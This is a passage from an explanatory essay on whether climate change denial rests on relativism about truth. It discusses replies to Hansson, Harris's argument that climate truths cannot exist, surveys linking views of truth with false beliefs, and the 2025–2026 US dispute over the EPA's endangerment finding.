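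Three cultural theorists, Verweij, Ney and Thompson, replied to Hansson in 2022. They argued that cultural theory explains how citizens perceive climate change without denying the science, and that one of its founders, Steve Rayner, had been a lead author for the IPCC. Hansson answered that he had criticised Douglas and Wildavsky, not cultural theory as a whole. He also quoted the end of a 2003 paper in which Douglas, Thompson and Verweij ask whether global warming puts the future of the world at risk and reply, "We don't have the answer to these questions." They recommend keeping rival points of view alive. Hansson seems right about the natural reading of this passage, though it expresses doubt about how dangerous warming is, not a belief that warming is unreal. He ended by noting that he and his critics agree that people are changing the climate and that emissions must fall urgently.

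### What deniers say about truth

Politicians sometimes sound like relativists. Baghramian mentions Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, who defended a false claim about the size of a crowd as "alternative facts", and Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani, who said that "truth isn't truth". But Conway presented the claim about the crowd as a correct account of what happened. People can state falsehoods, or refuse to correct them, without having any view about whether truth is relative. Vogelmann (2018), in *The Problem of Post-Truth*, calls "post-truth" a failed concept because it oversimplifies how truth and politics are related.

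Kusch (2020), in *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science*, also separates a defensible relativism from post-truth thinking. Kusch says most avowed relativists reject "vulgar relativism", the view that all standards are equally valid and nobody may judge another group's. Climate change deniers routinely claim that climate scientists are mistaken, which a vulgar relativist could not do.

Many deniers hold an unusually demanding view of truth. In September 2021 Tom Harris, who runs a Canadian group of climate change sceptics, wrote in *The Jakarta Post* that it is humorous to believe we know the truth about climate change. Magnis-Suseno (2021), in *No climate truth?*, quotes his reasoning, which we can set out as follows:

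1. According to Plato, truth is universal, necessary and certain.
2. Findings about nature are never necessary and certain.
3. So truth never applies to findings about nature, including findings about the climate.

The first step is mistaken because a claim can be true without being necessary or certain. The argument would also undermine Harris's own call for governments to spend money on adapting to "inevitable natural environmental changes", because calling these changes natural and inevitable is itself a claim about nature.

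Magnis-Suseno, a Catholic priest and philosopher, answered that logic and mathematics contain absolute truths, and that other truths are open to correction but still true. People rely on physics whenever they board an aeroplane, for example, although physicists have revised Newton's theory. This is a good reply, but the word "absolute" can mislead. Like Bloor, he uses it to mean beyond correction, and a finding that is open to correction can still be true for everyone.

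Harris and Bloor therefore share a very strict idea of absolute truth, and they agree that science never reaches it. Bloor concludes that we should be content with science's imperfect knowledge, whereas Harris concludes that we know nothing about the climate worth acting on. Bloor told Briatte that the scientists who attacked relativism in the 1990s had mistaken their allies for enemies, and that the real enemies were absolutists. The criticism fits Harris but is unfair to most absolutists, who do not demand certainty.

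Other researchers have noticed the same pattern as Harris. Kovaka (2019), in *Climate change denial and beliefs about science*, discusses Americans who say they are on the side of science while rejecting what they know most climate scientists accept. Kovaka attributes this to serious misconceptions about how scientific inquiry ought to look. For instance, someone who expects a proper science to deliver proof may take an error bar or a revised estimate as a sign that something is wrong.

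Read (2019), in *What Is New in Our Time*, finds a tension in libertarian climate change denial. Libertarians usually pride themselves on reason and objectivity, and the novelist Ayn Rand called her philosophy Objectivism. But truth limits what a person may reasonably believe, and Read thinks some libertarians resent even this limit. They end up treating belief as a personal choice, which he calls an extreme form of individualised relativism. This may describe some people's behaviour, but Read is interpreting their motives and has not measured them. If he is right, they arrived at something like relativism through a love of liberty, not through the influence of sociologists.

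### Surveys on truth and power

In 2017 the communication researchers Kelly Garrett and Brian Weeks published results from three national surveys, each of 500 to almost 1,000 Americans. They asked how much people trusted their intuition about facts, how strongly they thought beliefs should fit the evidence, and whether they thought facts depend on politics and power. They then compared the answers with people's beliefs about disputed subjects, including the causes of climate change and a supposed link between vaccines and autism.

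People who saw truth as political were more likely to believe falsehoods, while those who valued evidence tended to be more accurate. Trust in intuition predicted belief in conspiracy theories especially well. These patterns remained when the researchers controlled for other known influences on such beliefs.

These surveys are the best evidence that ideas about truth matter outside universities, but the respondents may not have been relativists. Somebody who agrees that the powerful dictate the facts may mean that officials lie, and a lie hides a truth that is the same for everyone. Conspiracy theorists typically believe in a hidden truth of this kind. The surveys also do not show whether these views came before the rejection of climate science, since people who already reject it have a reason to say that politics shapes what scientists report.

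### The American dispute of 2025 and 2026

A recent dispute in the United States shows how government opponents of climate policy argue. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to limit vehicle emissions. In July 2025 it proposed to withdraw this "endangerment finding". On the same day the Department of Energy published a report by five researchers the energy secretary had chosen.

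The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that many climate models exaggerate the warming, that American records show no long-term increase in most kinds of extreme weather, and that warming will do less economic damage than commonly believed. More than 85 scientists responded with a review of over 400 pages, in which they accused the five of selecting convenient data and misrepresenting published studies. In September the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

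Both sides argued about evidence and appealed to the same kinds of records. Neither suggested that models could be too sensitive from one perspective and accurate from another. Even the administration's slogan, "gold standard science", was about objectivity. In May 2025 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to follow this standard, which required science to be reproducible, transparent and open to falsification. Critics feared that political appointees would decide which research met the standard, and so misuse the idea of objective science rather than abandon it.

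When the EPA repealed the finding in February 2026, it relied mainly on a legal argument rather than on the Energy Department's report. It argued that the Clean Air Act, under which it had made the finding, does not authorise it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. A court can rule on that argument without deciding how much people have warmed the planet.
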